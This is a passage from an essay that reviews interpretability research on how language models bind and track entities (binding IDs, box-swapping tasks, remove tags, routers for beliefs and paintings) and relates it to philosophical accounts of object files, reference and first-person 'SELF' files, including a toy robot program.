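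The naming result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Alice's own sentence was intact and the model could have relied on it. Asking whether anyone is tall is a better test, because a single sign of a tall character should be enough for a "yes". The context contained one such sign, but the model's answer did not reflect it.

### Two facts on one word

If the previous-entity code cannot answer factual questions, models should struggle when a sentence requires them to attach two people to one word. Bogdan and Lindsey used sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" followed by "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks". The model then had to complete a statement about what Alice or Bob prepares or consumes. When it reaches "food", it has to connect the word with both Alice as the preparer and Bob as the consumer.

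Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Much larger open models also made frequent mistakes, as did GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. A model could score 75% by attaching one person correctly to each word and guessing about the other, so that score would not count as success. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models at the time, succeeded most consistently.

The sentences are short and grammatical, so the difficulty probably comes from the double attachment. Most models were almost perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one fact at each name.

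How Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeed is unknown because their activations are not public. They might store both pairs at "food", or one at "food" and the other at the full stop. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the problem by restating each fact in a separate sentence, but Bogdan and Lindsey's test required an immediate answer.

### Can an order code stand for a thing?

An ordering ID can be a token for a thing even though it comes from a place in a list. A cloakroom attendant may number coats in the order they arrive, but the number 12 still stands for one coat, because the attendant uses it to fetch that coat and no other. To count as such a token, the number must belong to the thing itself rather than to something that usually goes with it.

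In most of the texts above, each person appears in one statement, so the second person is also the subject of the second statement. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) separated the order of people from the order of statements with texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but appears in the second statement. In versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, the activation after a question about Carol was closer to the typical activation for a second statement than to that for a third in at least 96% of cases.

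Interventions supported this result. Zhou averaged the change in activation between a question about one fact and a question about another, then added this average to the activations for questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen switched to the intended fact 84% of the time, Gemma 54% and Llama 36%. In texts where one fact had two subjects, changes chosen by fact order redirected Qwen 65% of the time, while changes chosen by name order never did. Earlier in training, another model, OLMo-2, organised questions as if by the person's name, then switched to fact order before it could answer reliably.

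Alice and Bob share a number in these texts, so the number cannot be a token for either person. It is more like a token for the statement that they eat the apple. It can function as a token for a person only when no two people share a statement.

The entity number in the grid is a better candidate, because Jose's birthplace and home share it. But the sample texts give each person's attributes close together, so the number might belong to a passage rather than a person. Dai and colleagues did find that the grid largely survived when they changed the order of later attributes, although they designed that test mainly to examine the relation number. A stricter experiment would describe Alice, then Bob, and then return to Alice with a new fact. If the new fact got Alice's original number, the number would belong to her.

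### The five tests applied to binding IDs

Swapping IDs provides more direct evidence for a *separate token* than any of the experiments on human vision, because the researcher can change the ID and leave the rest of the activation alone. The ID does not have to depend on the name. Feng and Steinhardt also tested pairs of statements in which both people had the same name but came from different countries and had different hobbies. Swapping the IDs almost always made the model exchange their hobbies. However, the token may stand for a statement rather than a person, as Zhou's results suggest.

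The grid provides some evidence of shared storage, although Jose's attributes stay at separate words. The teacher in Perry's example could similarly keep one sheet of hometowns and one of majors, if each student had the same number on both. This arrangement is closer to Strawson's map, or to Goodman and Gray's filing without files, than to a card. The previous-entity code makes the comparison less clear, because a second record of Alice's trait exists at Bob's sentence and the model uses it for some questions but not others. No experiment here changed one ID for Jose and checked whether his birthplace and his home both changed.

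Nothing described in these texts changes, so they do not test *persistence through change*. However, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) uses binding IDs to study what happens when two boxes swap their contents.

As for *reference by relation*, replacing "France" with "Italy" makes the model treat Italy as Alice's country. It does not switch to a person who fits Italy better. The ID, not the description, determines whose attribute it is. The lexical mechanism instead finds the answer through the name. Neither result shows whether the model's record of Alice refers to anyone outside the text.

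Feng and Steinhardt came close to testing *joint use in reasoning*. In their example, Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, and the model has to work out which colour Elizabeth likes. The model was right about three quarters of the time, but only about a quarter of the time after the researchers swapped the IDs, so the inference depended on the ID. However, the text gives the colour preference to "the person living in Paris", and the model can connect it to Elizabeth only by recognising that she fits this description. A proper test would attach two facts directly to one person and ask a question that needs both. The 2026 texts by Dai and colleagues already give Jose both a birthplace and a home, but each question asked for only one of them.

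## How language models follow entities through change, and whether they refer to them

A model with a file on Alice should be able to follow her when she moves from France to Spain, just as Perry's teacher keeps a student's card when the student changes seats. Researchers cannot test this with most of the texts they use to study binding IDs, because nothing in those texts changes.

### Moving objects between boxes

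Kim and Schuster (2023) designed a task in which the facts change, in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. A text lists the contents of several boxes and then describes a series of operations. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". The table traces a short example in which Box 5 starts empty.

| Sentence | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting contents | book | apple | brain | – |
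| Move the book into Box 2. | – | apple, book | brain | – |
| Put the bell into Box 4. | – | apple, book | brain, bell | – |
| Move the bell and the brain into Box 5. | – | apple, book | – | bell, brain |

A model that just copied the opening description would answer "the apple" for Box 2 and leave out the book. The full task has seven boxes, up to three objects in each, and twelve operations, with a question about every box at every stage.

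Kim and Schuster found that an earlier result gave little evidence that language models track changes to entities. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues reported that a probe could read the contents of beakers from a model's activations about 75% of the time. In 87.6% of the cases, the beaker either still had its original contents or was now empty, and an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" is enough to show that the beaker is empty. In the remaining cases, the probe was right 3.1% of the time.

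The boxes task blocks such shortcuts. The objects are random, so it doesn't help to know that eggs often end up in bowls, and no operation simply empties a box. In one version, the examples in the prompt use different words from the test, such as "furby" and "container". Another version includes instructions to move "the contents" of a box without naming them, so the correct answer depends on what the box already holds. Kim and Schuster also compared the models with a baseline that guessed up to three objects from the clauses that mention the box, which is harder to beat than guessing from the whole text.

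GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. A GPT-3.5 model consistently beat the guesser, and after seven operations on a box it still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. Unlike the GPT-3 models, the GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of code, so Kim and Schuster suggested that following variables through a program teaches a model to follow objects. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open models.

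Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, suspected that the boxes task was more like running a program than reading. They wrote short stories about someone tidying a room, and asked 48 people and a range of models where an object ended up. People answered 87% of open questions correctly when there was one object in one place, but 65% when there were three objects with interleaved moves. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect throughout. A model with 410 million parameters matched people on an easier test, which compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong continuation. The comparison favours the models, because people had 40 seconds to read each story, while a transformer can attend to every word as it answers.

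On the boxes task, Llama-3.1-70B, released in 2024, gave a box's exact contents 91.5% of the time after one operation on it and 55.3% after seven. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados (2025) found in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track changing states, especially when they wrote out their reasoning, but older models often failed after a certain number of steps. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these, so the scores don't measure what language models can do now.

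### A circuit for boxes that stay the same

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how Llama-7B answers when no operations change the boxes' contents. The text has statements like "The apple is in Box F" and ends with "Box F contains the". They looked for the *attention heads* responsible, the separate attention steps that a layer runs in parallel. To test a connection between two heads, they replaced the signal passing along it with the signal from a different text and measured how much less likely the right answer became.

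They found 72 heads in four groups, which work in sequence:

1. At the first "F", heads collect information about the statement that contains it.
2. At the "F" in the question, heads retrieve this information from the first "F".
3. At the final word, heads retrieve it from the "F" in the question.
4. Other heads at the final word use it to attend to "apple" and copy the word.

The first three groups of heads pass on the statement's position in the text, and only the last group reads the word "apple". With every other head disabled, the 72 heads in these groups were as accurate as the whole model, at 66%, while random sets of 72 heads almost always failed. Versions of the model with further training on arithmetic scored 82%. They relied largely on the same heads, which seemed to handle the position information better after that training.

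### Working out the contents when the question comes

When an operation changes a box, the model could update its information about the box immediately, or leave that information unchanged and work out the answer at the end. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for signs of each strategy in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

They trained two sets of probes on the last word before the answer. The first set predicted which box each object was in. Counting only objects that the text had mentioned, it was right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set predicted only whether each object was in the box the question was about, and it was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had therefore encoded what was in that box, but apparently not where the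 other objects were.

The model doesn't seem to store the up-to-date contents at the operations either. Probes at the box numbers there found only 29% of the objects in the box, and most of the objects they predicted were not in it. The model also didn't seem to go through the operations one by one in successive layers. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but both were easiest to read at about the same depth.

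Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information all at once when it reaches the question. A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent, since the network could encode it in a form the probe can't detect. Their experiments on individual operations provide better evidence.

When an object is put in a box, the model binds it to the box with four groups of heads, as it does for an object that was there from the start. The groups that tie the object to the box contain mostly different heads in the two cases, but do a similar job. The model also encodes place information in much the same directions in activation space. CodeLlama had more trouble when a box held both original and added objects. It usually named only one set, and gave the full contents only about 19% of the time.

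### Removal as a tag on the object

Removing an object works differently. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each possible answer with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but the jar's score rose much less, so the jar fell in the ranking. It also fell when the question was about a different box.

This suggests that the model marks the jar as removed without using information about which box it came from. A probe could detect this mark at both the word "jar" and the box number. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark at "jar", the model named the jar again. Erasing it at the box number did not have this effect, so the model seems to use only the mark on the object, which they call a *remove tag*.

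In the original task, the tag gives the right answer because there is never more than one jar. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which the tag should cause mistakes. The last two columns show the proportion of cases where the model wrongly left out the object.

| Text | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | the hat | 84% | 49% |
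| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | the pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | the peach | 62% | 1% |

The first text describes an impossible action, removing a hat from a box it isn't in, so a person might wonder whether the writer had meant Box 3. The two pills are a fairer test. Erasing the tag corrected 73% of CodeLlama's mistakes with the pills and 24% of its mistakes with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of the operations right. Llama, the larger model, hardly ever failed with the peach, so something in it must be able to override the tag.

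The pills are also relevant to the test of a *separate token*. A model with a token for each pill could mark one as removed and keep the other, whereas a model that attaches the tag to the word "pill" treats both pills as one thing.

Tang and colleagues explain a move as a removal plus an addition, in which the object gets a remove tag and the new box gets a mark that the object is there. But if the tag suppressed the object everywhere, it should also suppress it in the new box. Perhaps the mark is usually strong enough to outweigh the tag.

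### Redirecting a box to another box's contents

Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg studied swaps in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R is followed by a question about what Box R contains.

Suppose that the boxes and their objects have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2. The model could rewrite these bindings at the swap, so that the sock gets Box R's ID. Or it could keep them and apply a rule when the question comes:

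0 → 1, 1 → 0, 2 → 2

The rule changes Box R's ID from 0 to 1, so the model retrieves the sock, whose ID has been 1 all along.

Evidence from four Gemma and Llama models favours the rule. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the word "sock" in the opening description, without passing through an updated record at Box R. Oh and Demberg also copied in activations from a text with different facts. Doing this at the end of the swap sentence had only a limited effect on the answer about the box in question, while doing it just before the answer had a stronger effect, whichever box the question was about.

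In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg found 38 attention heads out of 672 that could do the task almost alone. These heads chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of heads. To test what one group of these heads did, they wrote a second text in which the answer was an egg and came first in the list. They then copied the group's attention patterns from that text into the model's run on the original text. This shifted the model's answer towards the rabbit, the first object in the original list, and hardly at all towards the egg. These heads were therefore selecting a position to read from, like the pointers in a lookback.

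The other models also redirected the lookup. In Gemma, the match between queries and keys determined where the heads attended, while in Llama it was mostly the keys. All the main tests used a single swap, so it isn't clear how a model would handle a long series of swaps.

### Does a record persist if nobody updates it?

These studies suggest that the models keep the original facts and the changes to them, but not an up-to-date record of the resulting state. A bank could work the same way if it kept a list of deposits and withdrawals and calculated a balance only when a customer asked for one.

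Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, shows how much such a list can contain. The texts were stories in which people pick things up, walk around and put things down. If Mary picks up a football and goes to the garden, the football is in the garden too, although no sentence mentions this. A linear probe on the activation at the end of each sentence gave the right location for an object only 42% of the time. Liu then trained a program to use each sentence's activation to decide what had changed, and to carry everything else forward. The program followed where people were and who held what, and found the objects with a fixed rule:

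- If someone is holding the object, it is where that person is.
- If nobody is holding it, it is where it was after the previous sentence.

This raised accuracy to 98.1%, or 97.3% when the program could use only the sentences so far. The program, not the language model, carried the information forward. The activations contained enough information about each change to reconstruct the whole story, but this doesn't show that the model did so.

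In the test of *persistence through change*, the teacher keeps the same card, which is the token, and changes the entry on it. A model that works out the answer when asked keeps the token but doesn't change the entry. Box R's binding ID stays in place through the swap and helps produce the later answer, which gives the model the kind of causal chain Perry required. The model is like a teacher who leaves the card unchanged and clips a note about the seat change to it. She can still keep track of the student as long as she reads the note every time.

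The strategy passes a weak version of the test but fails a stronger one that requires a current record to exist between questions. The remove tag does worse than the rebinding rule because it describes pills in general, not the contents of one box. An experimenter could also test for a stored record by asking about the same box several times. The same mistake should recur however the question is phrased if the model updated a record wrongly, whereas its mistakes could vary if it worked out each answer afresh.

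A model can write a current record in its reasoning. If it writes "Box 1 now contains the peach and the watch", it can later read the contents from that sentence. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as the only thing that persists from one cycle of a model's computation to the next. The written sentence would pass the stronger test, but it is part of the text, not a file inside the network.

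### What is true in a painting, a belief or the past

A cup can be blue in reality and green in a painting. The cup has not changed, but a reader has to remember both colours and know which one a question is about. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts *mental spaces* and argued that paintings, beliefs, past times and hypothetical situations all work alike. Theories of meaning usually treat these contexts separately because they follow different rules of inference.

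Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether language models use a single mechanism for different mental spaces, such as reality and a painting. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes at a later mention of a cup recovered its real colour 96% of the time and its colour in a painting 94% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then trained an intervention to find a few directions in activation space that control which colour the model chooses, and called what these directions encode a *router*.

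Directions trained on one kind of context also worked on others. In Qwen, they changed the answer 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 28% to 38% for random directions. Two other small models gave similar results, though the transfer was weaker in one. A trained intervention can sometimes control a network through a mechanism the network does not normally use, so the comparison with random directions matters. Simpler directions, calculated by subtracting averages, did no better than random ones.

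The model encodes the colour itself separately, in what Steele and colleagues call a value slot. This slot is part of an activation, unlike the containers in Slot Attention. According to a companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), directions at the colour word that control the model's answers about a belief have 89% to 95% as much effect on its answers about reality. The routers for belief and reality, however, were not interchangeable.

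More complicated contexts have their own routers. For example, "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" combines belief and the past. The directions that selected Alice's past belief had no effect on her present one, and vice versa, though both beliefs used the same value slot. This is surprising if one router handles both beliefs and past times. The shared directions might mark only that a colour is not the real one, in which case something else would distinguish a belief from a painting.

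Steele and colleagues also gave models a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. In Qwen, intervening on one set of directions always changed the colour the model reported but never the recipient. Intervening on another set always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model. If both answers came from one entry in a file, changing that entry should change both, so this result counts against *shared storage* and complicates *joint use in reasoning*. The model seems to read the colour word again for each purpose, using different features of the word each time.

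### Indexed files

Recanati's theory has something similar to a router. An *indexed file* is a file in one person's mind that stands for a file in someone else's, and the index identifies that other person. Suppose an astronomer knows Hesperus is Phosphorus and has one ordinary file on Venus. To understand the stargazer, who does not know this, she needs two indexed files, one for each of the stargazer's files. She can then predict that the stargazer will look for Phosphorus only before sunrise, without becoming confused about Venus herself.

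A router resembles an index because it assigns information to a perspective without changing the information. It can also apply to a painting inside a belief, much as one person can think about how a second person thinks about a third. But paintings and past times have no object files of their own. A mechanism that treats Alice's belief like a painting may represent only which colour goes with which context, not how Alice thinks of the cup.

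The experiments could not distinguish indexed files from a router for perspectives such as "what Alice believes", because each context gave the cup one colour and Steele and colleagues never used two names for one thing. A suitable test would give the model a text saying that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, but that Alice does not know this and believes Hesperus is red and Phosphorus is white. A router alone could not keep the two colours apart. The model would need two separate IDs within Alice's perspective for what it treats as one planet elsewhere, and those IDs would be good evidence of indexed files.

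### Placeholders in a text

The boxes and the rabbit exist only in a made-up text, and a model can follow the rabbit perfectly anyway. The main objection to calling these mechanisms object files is that they might just be discourse referents, like the listener's record of the President in the dream.

Discourse referents explain how later words can refer to something that earlier words introduced. Kim and Schuster give the example of a recipe in which the cook puts flour in "a bowl" and makes sure the batter doesn't have "any lumps". A later sentence can call the bowl "it", but "any lumps" doesn't introduce anything to refer to. The linguist Irene Heim described a listener as keeping file cards, starting a new one on hearing "a woman" and adding to it on hearing "she". The text is true if things in the world fit the cards.

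Such a card has no connection to a particular woman, since any woman who fits will do. The models' IDs look much like this. When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects in their stories with invented words, or with impossible things such as a cathedral put in a drawer, accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. The mechanism evidently works the same way whether or not the word has anything to refer to.

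Steele and colleagues' router separates what the text presents as real from what it presents as imagined. It distinguishes the cup's colour "in reality" from its colour in the painting, but both are parts of an invented text, so the objection still applies here too.

People also use discourse referents when they talk about real things. If a user tells a model that her neighbour Ana has moved to Spain, the model may handle "Ana" exactly as it would in a story. The mechanism alone does not determine whether the resulting record is about Ana. That may depend on where the information came from.

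### Words with a history

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen defend this kind of view in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered the axioms named after him, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. These people still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it from others in a chain that goes back to him.

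According to Mandelkern and Linzen, a language model may be able to refer to Peano even though, like everyone alive today, it has never seen him. People wrote "Peano" in its training data to talk about him, which connects the model's use of the name to him, and this connection may be enough for its words to refer. If ants happened to trace the name in sand, it would refer to nobody, because their path would have no connection to him.

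If they are right, a model's use of "Peano" passes the test of *reference by relation*. The name would still refer to Peano, not Dedekind, despite the false information about the axioms. The argument does not support the same conclusion for the rabbit in Box R, because no chain leads from the word "rabbit" to a particular rabbit. For Ana, the chain would go through the user who wrote about her.

The philosopher Gary Ostertag rejects this use of the theory because a chain of use does not automatically preserve a name's reference. On Saul Kripke's account, a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain. If a language model has no intentions, it fails this test even for famous names, and its output "Peano" may have a meaning for readers without the model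 referring to anyone.

This objection is stronger for words than for files. A visual index, if it exists, refers to a moving cross through its connection to the cross, without any intention to refer. A record inside a model might likewise refer without the model being a speaker. But some relation must connect the record to its object, as intention connects a name to its bearer. It cannot be enough that the record came from text about Peano, since everything in the model came from text about something.

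Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose such a relation in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). On their view, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection has given it the function of carrying that information. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. Training selects in a similar way, by keeping the internal states that help a model do well.

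What a state represents then depends on what training rewarded. Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching text, true or not, though Coelho Mollo and Millière think that in limited domains it can select states that represent the world. They make a stronger case for training on human preferences, because if people reward answers for being true, the states that produce those answers can acquire the function of tracking facts. They conclude that a model can refer to things without a camera or a body, and that having them would not guarantee reference.

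A lasting representation of Peano could pass the reference test on this account. Binding IDs are harder to judge, because training never selected ID 1 to stand for Ana or anyone else. That need not count against them, since evolution did not select a visual index to stand for any particular cross either. Evolution could select a mechanism that assigns an index to whatever object is in view, and that object then determines what the index refers to.

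An ID might refer to Ana in the same way if training had selected the mechanism because it follows the real people users describe. But the mechanism also has to follow rabbits in invented boxes, and training rewards it just as much for helping to predict fiction. If its function is only to keep track of which thing in a text is which, the ID is a discourse referent even when the text is about Ana, and it is the user who refers to her.

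## What a file about oneself needs, and programs written to have one

A person can have a file that refers to herself but is not her SELF file. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with each lap. Finally he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it.

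Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, asks what he came to believe when he realized that he was the shopper with the torn sack. He already believed that this shopper was making a mess, so that belief does not explain why he stopped. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain it either, unless he also believed "I am John Perry". Descriptions have the same problem, and they can also be wrong. Suppose he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, but had forgotten that he had shaved. The description would not fit him, yet his belief "I am making a mess" would still be true.

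Perry could have seen himself without realizing that he was the one making the mess. He imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which he sees a shopper, points and says truly, "He is making a mess." An object file on this shopper would track Perry without relying on a description, but Perry says he would have pushed his cart faster to try to catch the man. Kaplan's man with the burning pants makes the same mistake, though in the original version, in *Demonstratives* (1989), he sees his reflection in a window.

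People can even act on themselves without using a SELF file. In an example from Molyneux and Teller's *Modeling De Se Belief*, Perry works for a lottery and learns that a Mr. Perry has won. He posts the winnings to the address on record, which is his own, but thinks he is sending them to somebody else.

### Hunger, lint and lettuce

In *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023), a soldier called Elwood has lost his memory. He reads a list of missing soldiers and cannot tell which one he is. But when a nurse brings him a tray of food, he knows who is hungry, whose mouth the food should go into and whose arm will move when he decides to reach for it.

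Elwood's knowledge illustrates two requirements on a SELF file. It has to take in information from *self-informative* sources, such as hunger and the sense of where one's limbs are, which normally provide information only about the person who has them. Its contents also have to lead straight to *self-effecting* actions, which normally affect the person who performs them. Perry (1998), in *The Self*, gives an example of both. The physicist Ernst Mach once saw a shabby-looking man at the far end of a bus and did not realise that he was looking into a mirror. Mach would have walked over to the man to check his vest for lint, but he would have checked his own vest by looking down, and he could have removed any lint with a quick brushing movement that works only on one's own vest.

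Neither requirement is enough alone. A hospital monitor gets pulse information only from Elwood, but it can't move his arm. A remote control can move a machine without storing anything about it. Perry says "normally" because a scientist could connect one person's stomach to another's brain, so that one ate and the other felt full.

A SELF file can hold other information too. People look up their own phone numbers the same way they look up anyone else's, and Perry might learn from his wife that he has lettuce in his teeth. They can add such facts to the file only if they recognise that the facts are about them. According to Perry, chimpanzees and some birds do this when they pass the mirror test, because they combine what they see in the mirror with what they already know about themselves.

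This seems to make the explanation circular, because a thinker apparently needs a concept of herself to decide what goes in the file. Recanati replies in *De facto and de jure reflexivity* that some information is first-personal from the start. Elwood doesn't feel hunger and then work out whose it is. So the file can start with such information, and the rest can be added later.

### Reference that does not depend on tracking

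An object file refers to whatever the visual system is following, and it can lose its object. Recanati (2009), in *De re and de se*, says the same about a thinker's file on a man she sees dancing. The file lasts only while she can perceive or attend to him, and after that its information has to move to other files. If she looks away and back, she may also mistake another man for him.

The role of "here" creates a similar difficulty. Perry imagines being in Tokyo on Tuesday and in Palo Alto on Friday. On Tuesday he thinks "Japanese is the official language here", and on Friday "Senator Stanford used to live near here". Both thoughts are true, but he cannot combine them, because no single place fits both. Thoughts with "I" don't have this problem, since a person is only ever identical with herself. Recanati (2014) concludes in *First person thought* that the SELF file is certain to refer to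 the thinker, because identity fixes its reference.

The thinker does not need an accurate picture of herself either. Kaplan imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, raised so that their minds stay exactly alike. Each thinks, "My brother was born before I was." Castor is right and Pollux is wrong, so they must be thinking about different people. But the twins have the same picture of themselves, so they could not refer to different people if "I" referred to whoever fitted that picture. If it fitted neither of them, both might refer to a third person.

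The guarantee covers only what the file is about. A SELF file can still contain false entries, as the teacher's card can. The guarantee also holds only if it is clear whose file it is. This is usually clear for a person, but it may not be for a robot, whose files, sensors and motors can be in different places.

### A robot and its reflection

The following program is a toy robot with a SELF file and a file on "the robot in the mirror". It has sensors for its battery and its arm, but it can detect an oil leak only by camera.

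```
SELF   = new file
MIRROR = new file          # "the robot in the mirror"

repeat:
    at random times, raise or lower own arm
    SELF.battery = own battery sensor
    SELF.arm     = own joint sensor
    if the camera shows the robot in the mirror:
        MIRROR.arm  = arm position in the image
        MIRROR.leak = whether oil is dripping in the image

    if MIRROR.arm has matched SELF.arm for ten moves:
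        copy the entries in MIRROR into SELF
        MIRROR = SELF      # one file with two names

    if SELF.leak:          run own motors, drive to repair shop
    else if MIRROR.leak:   say "You are leaking oil"
```

Suppose the robot is leaking and is standing in front of a mirror.

| | SELF file | MIRROR file | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | battery 80%, arm down | arm down, leaking | Warns its reflection |
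| After ten matching moves | battery 80%, arm up, leaking | the same file | Drives to the repair shop |

The robot's behaviour changed between the two rows because the leak entry was now in the file that controls the motors, although the robot had received no new information about the leak. If it also had a rule to call for a tow when it had a leak and a low battery, it could now combine the camera's information with the battery sensor's reading. People combine information in this way when they trade on identity.

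Molyneux and Teller describe a similar agent, with a file labelled "Designated Agent". When the agent decides that somebody should do something, it sends the instruction to its own body if that person's file is linked to the Designated Agent file, and otherwise broadcasts it to others. They suggest that the agent could wave an arm to find out whether the man in the mirror is the designated agent. They avoid the labels "me" and "self" because using them would assume what they want to explain. On their view, a belief is about oneself as oneself because of how it leads to action, and it needs no special subjective ingredient. They say their model covers only part of the human concept of a self.

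The toy robot can merge the files by mistake. If the "mirror" is really a window, and a leaking robot behind it copies every movement, the first robot will drive to the repair shop even though nothing is wrong with it. Its SELF file then contains a false entry about itself, not a true entry about the other robot, because the file is still connected to the first robot's battery sensor, joint sensor and motors. If an engineer connected the file by radio to the second robot's sensors and motors instead, it would be reasonable to say that the file was about the second robot, wherever the computer was. So whose file it is depends partly on which body it is used to monitor and control.

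### Does the robot need the word "I"?

The choice of the name SELF has no effect on how the program behaves. Anderson and Perlis show this in *The roots of self-awareness* with a leaking robot called JP-B4. Its repair program finds a leaking robot, grabs it and tows it to the shop. If JP-B4 stores the sentence "I am leaking oil", it will look for a robot called "I" and report that it can't find one. A programmer could instead add a rule that makes JP-B4 drive to the shop whenever the leaking robot's name is "JP-B4". The name would then have the role that "I" has in Perry's account, and a separate language program could still translate it into "I" when the robot spoke.

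The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that indexicals, words like "I", are not essential to guiding action. Perry partly agrees. In 2023 he wrote that he had never claimed thought needs "mental indexicals", only that the traditional theory of belief has trouble explaining what words like "I" add to explanations of behaviour. *Now*, a paper on artificial agents, recommends building indexicality into the interaction between reasoning and acting rather than into the language in which an agent stores its beliefs.

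Some philosophers go further and deny that first-person thought has any special role in action. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever call the whole topic an illusion, though *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* describes Perry's answer to them as devastating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* illustrates the difficulty for the sceptics with François and Anais, who share all the relevant impersonal beliefs and desires, yet François ducks and Anais runs for help. A defender of first-person thought can explain this by saying that François also believes that he himself is François. A sceptic could point to the different actions open to each of them. In the toy robot, at least, the wiring between one file and the motors explains the action, and both sides could accept that while disagreeing about whether to call it a belief.

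Stuart Shapiro and his colleagues built a robot with a connection of this kind in a project for NASA. A program called Cassie controlled the robot, which had wheels and cameras (Shapiro, 1998, *Embodied Cassie*). Cassie stored its beliefs as logical statements, and a variable called \*I held the symbol that stood for Cassie itself, B1. When someone asked Cassie to find the green robot, the function that carried out the search also stored the statement that B1 had found it, so Cassie did not have to observe itself and infer who had found the robot. The program's planner also read \*I to determine which agent's actions it could perform.

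B1 therefore meets both requirements in a simple way, with its own actions as the source of information. The same reasoning program could also run with a simulated body, without changes to its upper levels. In that case B1 presumably stands for a simulated robot, although the symbol itself is unchanged.

Brody, Barham and colleagues (2016), in *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction*, propose connecting a robot's symbol for itself to something like *efference copy*, the copy of a movement command that an animal's nervous system uses to predict the movement's sensory effects. A robot could use such predictions to recognise its own movements, as the toy robot does when it compares its arm with the one in the mirror.

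### The shape that stands for you

People can associate something new with themselves very quickly. In *Perceptual Effects of Social Salience* (2012), the psychologists Jie Sui, Xun He and Glyn Humphreys told participants that one simple shape, such as a triangle, stood for them, another for their best friend and a third for a stranger. A shape and a label such as "you" then appeared together for 100 milliseconds (ms), and participants judged whether the two matched.

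Across five experiments, people were faster and more accurate with the shape that stood for them. In such tasks, the speed advantage is usually tens of milliseconds. The association was new and arbitrary, so long experience with the shape could not explain the participants' speed. The advantage increased when the shapes were harder to see, which Sui and colleagues took as a sign that the association affected perception.

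Other psychologists think the effect arises later, in memory or in the decision. When shapes are hard to see, people may rely more on the association they remember best, even if they see all the shapes equally well. In 2016, Timo Stein and colleagues tested perception more directly by showing a flickering pattern to one eye, which can keep an image in the other eye out of awareness for several seconds. Images that participants had associated with themselves became visible no sooner than other images. Neil Macrae and colleagues used a similar method in 2017 and reported that self-associated images did become visible sooner.

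In 2019, Markus Janczyk, Humphreys and Sui tested which stage of processing produces the self advantage by giving people two tasks in quick succession. When the tasks overlap, the brain can begin to perceive the second stimulus but has to delay the decision about it until it has finished with the first. Perceiving the second stimulus faster should therefore make little difference to the response time, because the decision has to wait anyway. The self advantage remained, which suggests that it arises at a central stage such as memory or decision. This is the most informative of these results, partly because Humphreys and Sui were among the psychologists who had proposed the perceptual explanation. It doesn't exclude a small additional effect on perception.

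For the SELF file, the location of the effect matters less than the fact that participants felt nothing in the triangle and could not move it by moving themselves. They may have remembered the triangle best because "you" is an especially well-connected idea. The task shows that associating something with oneself changes how people process it, but a better test of a SELF file would give the triangle a property that required action. For example, if the triangle caught fire on the screen, participants might need to press one key to protect themselves and another to warn their friend.

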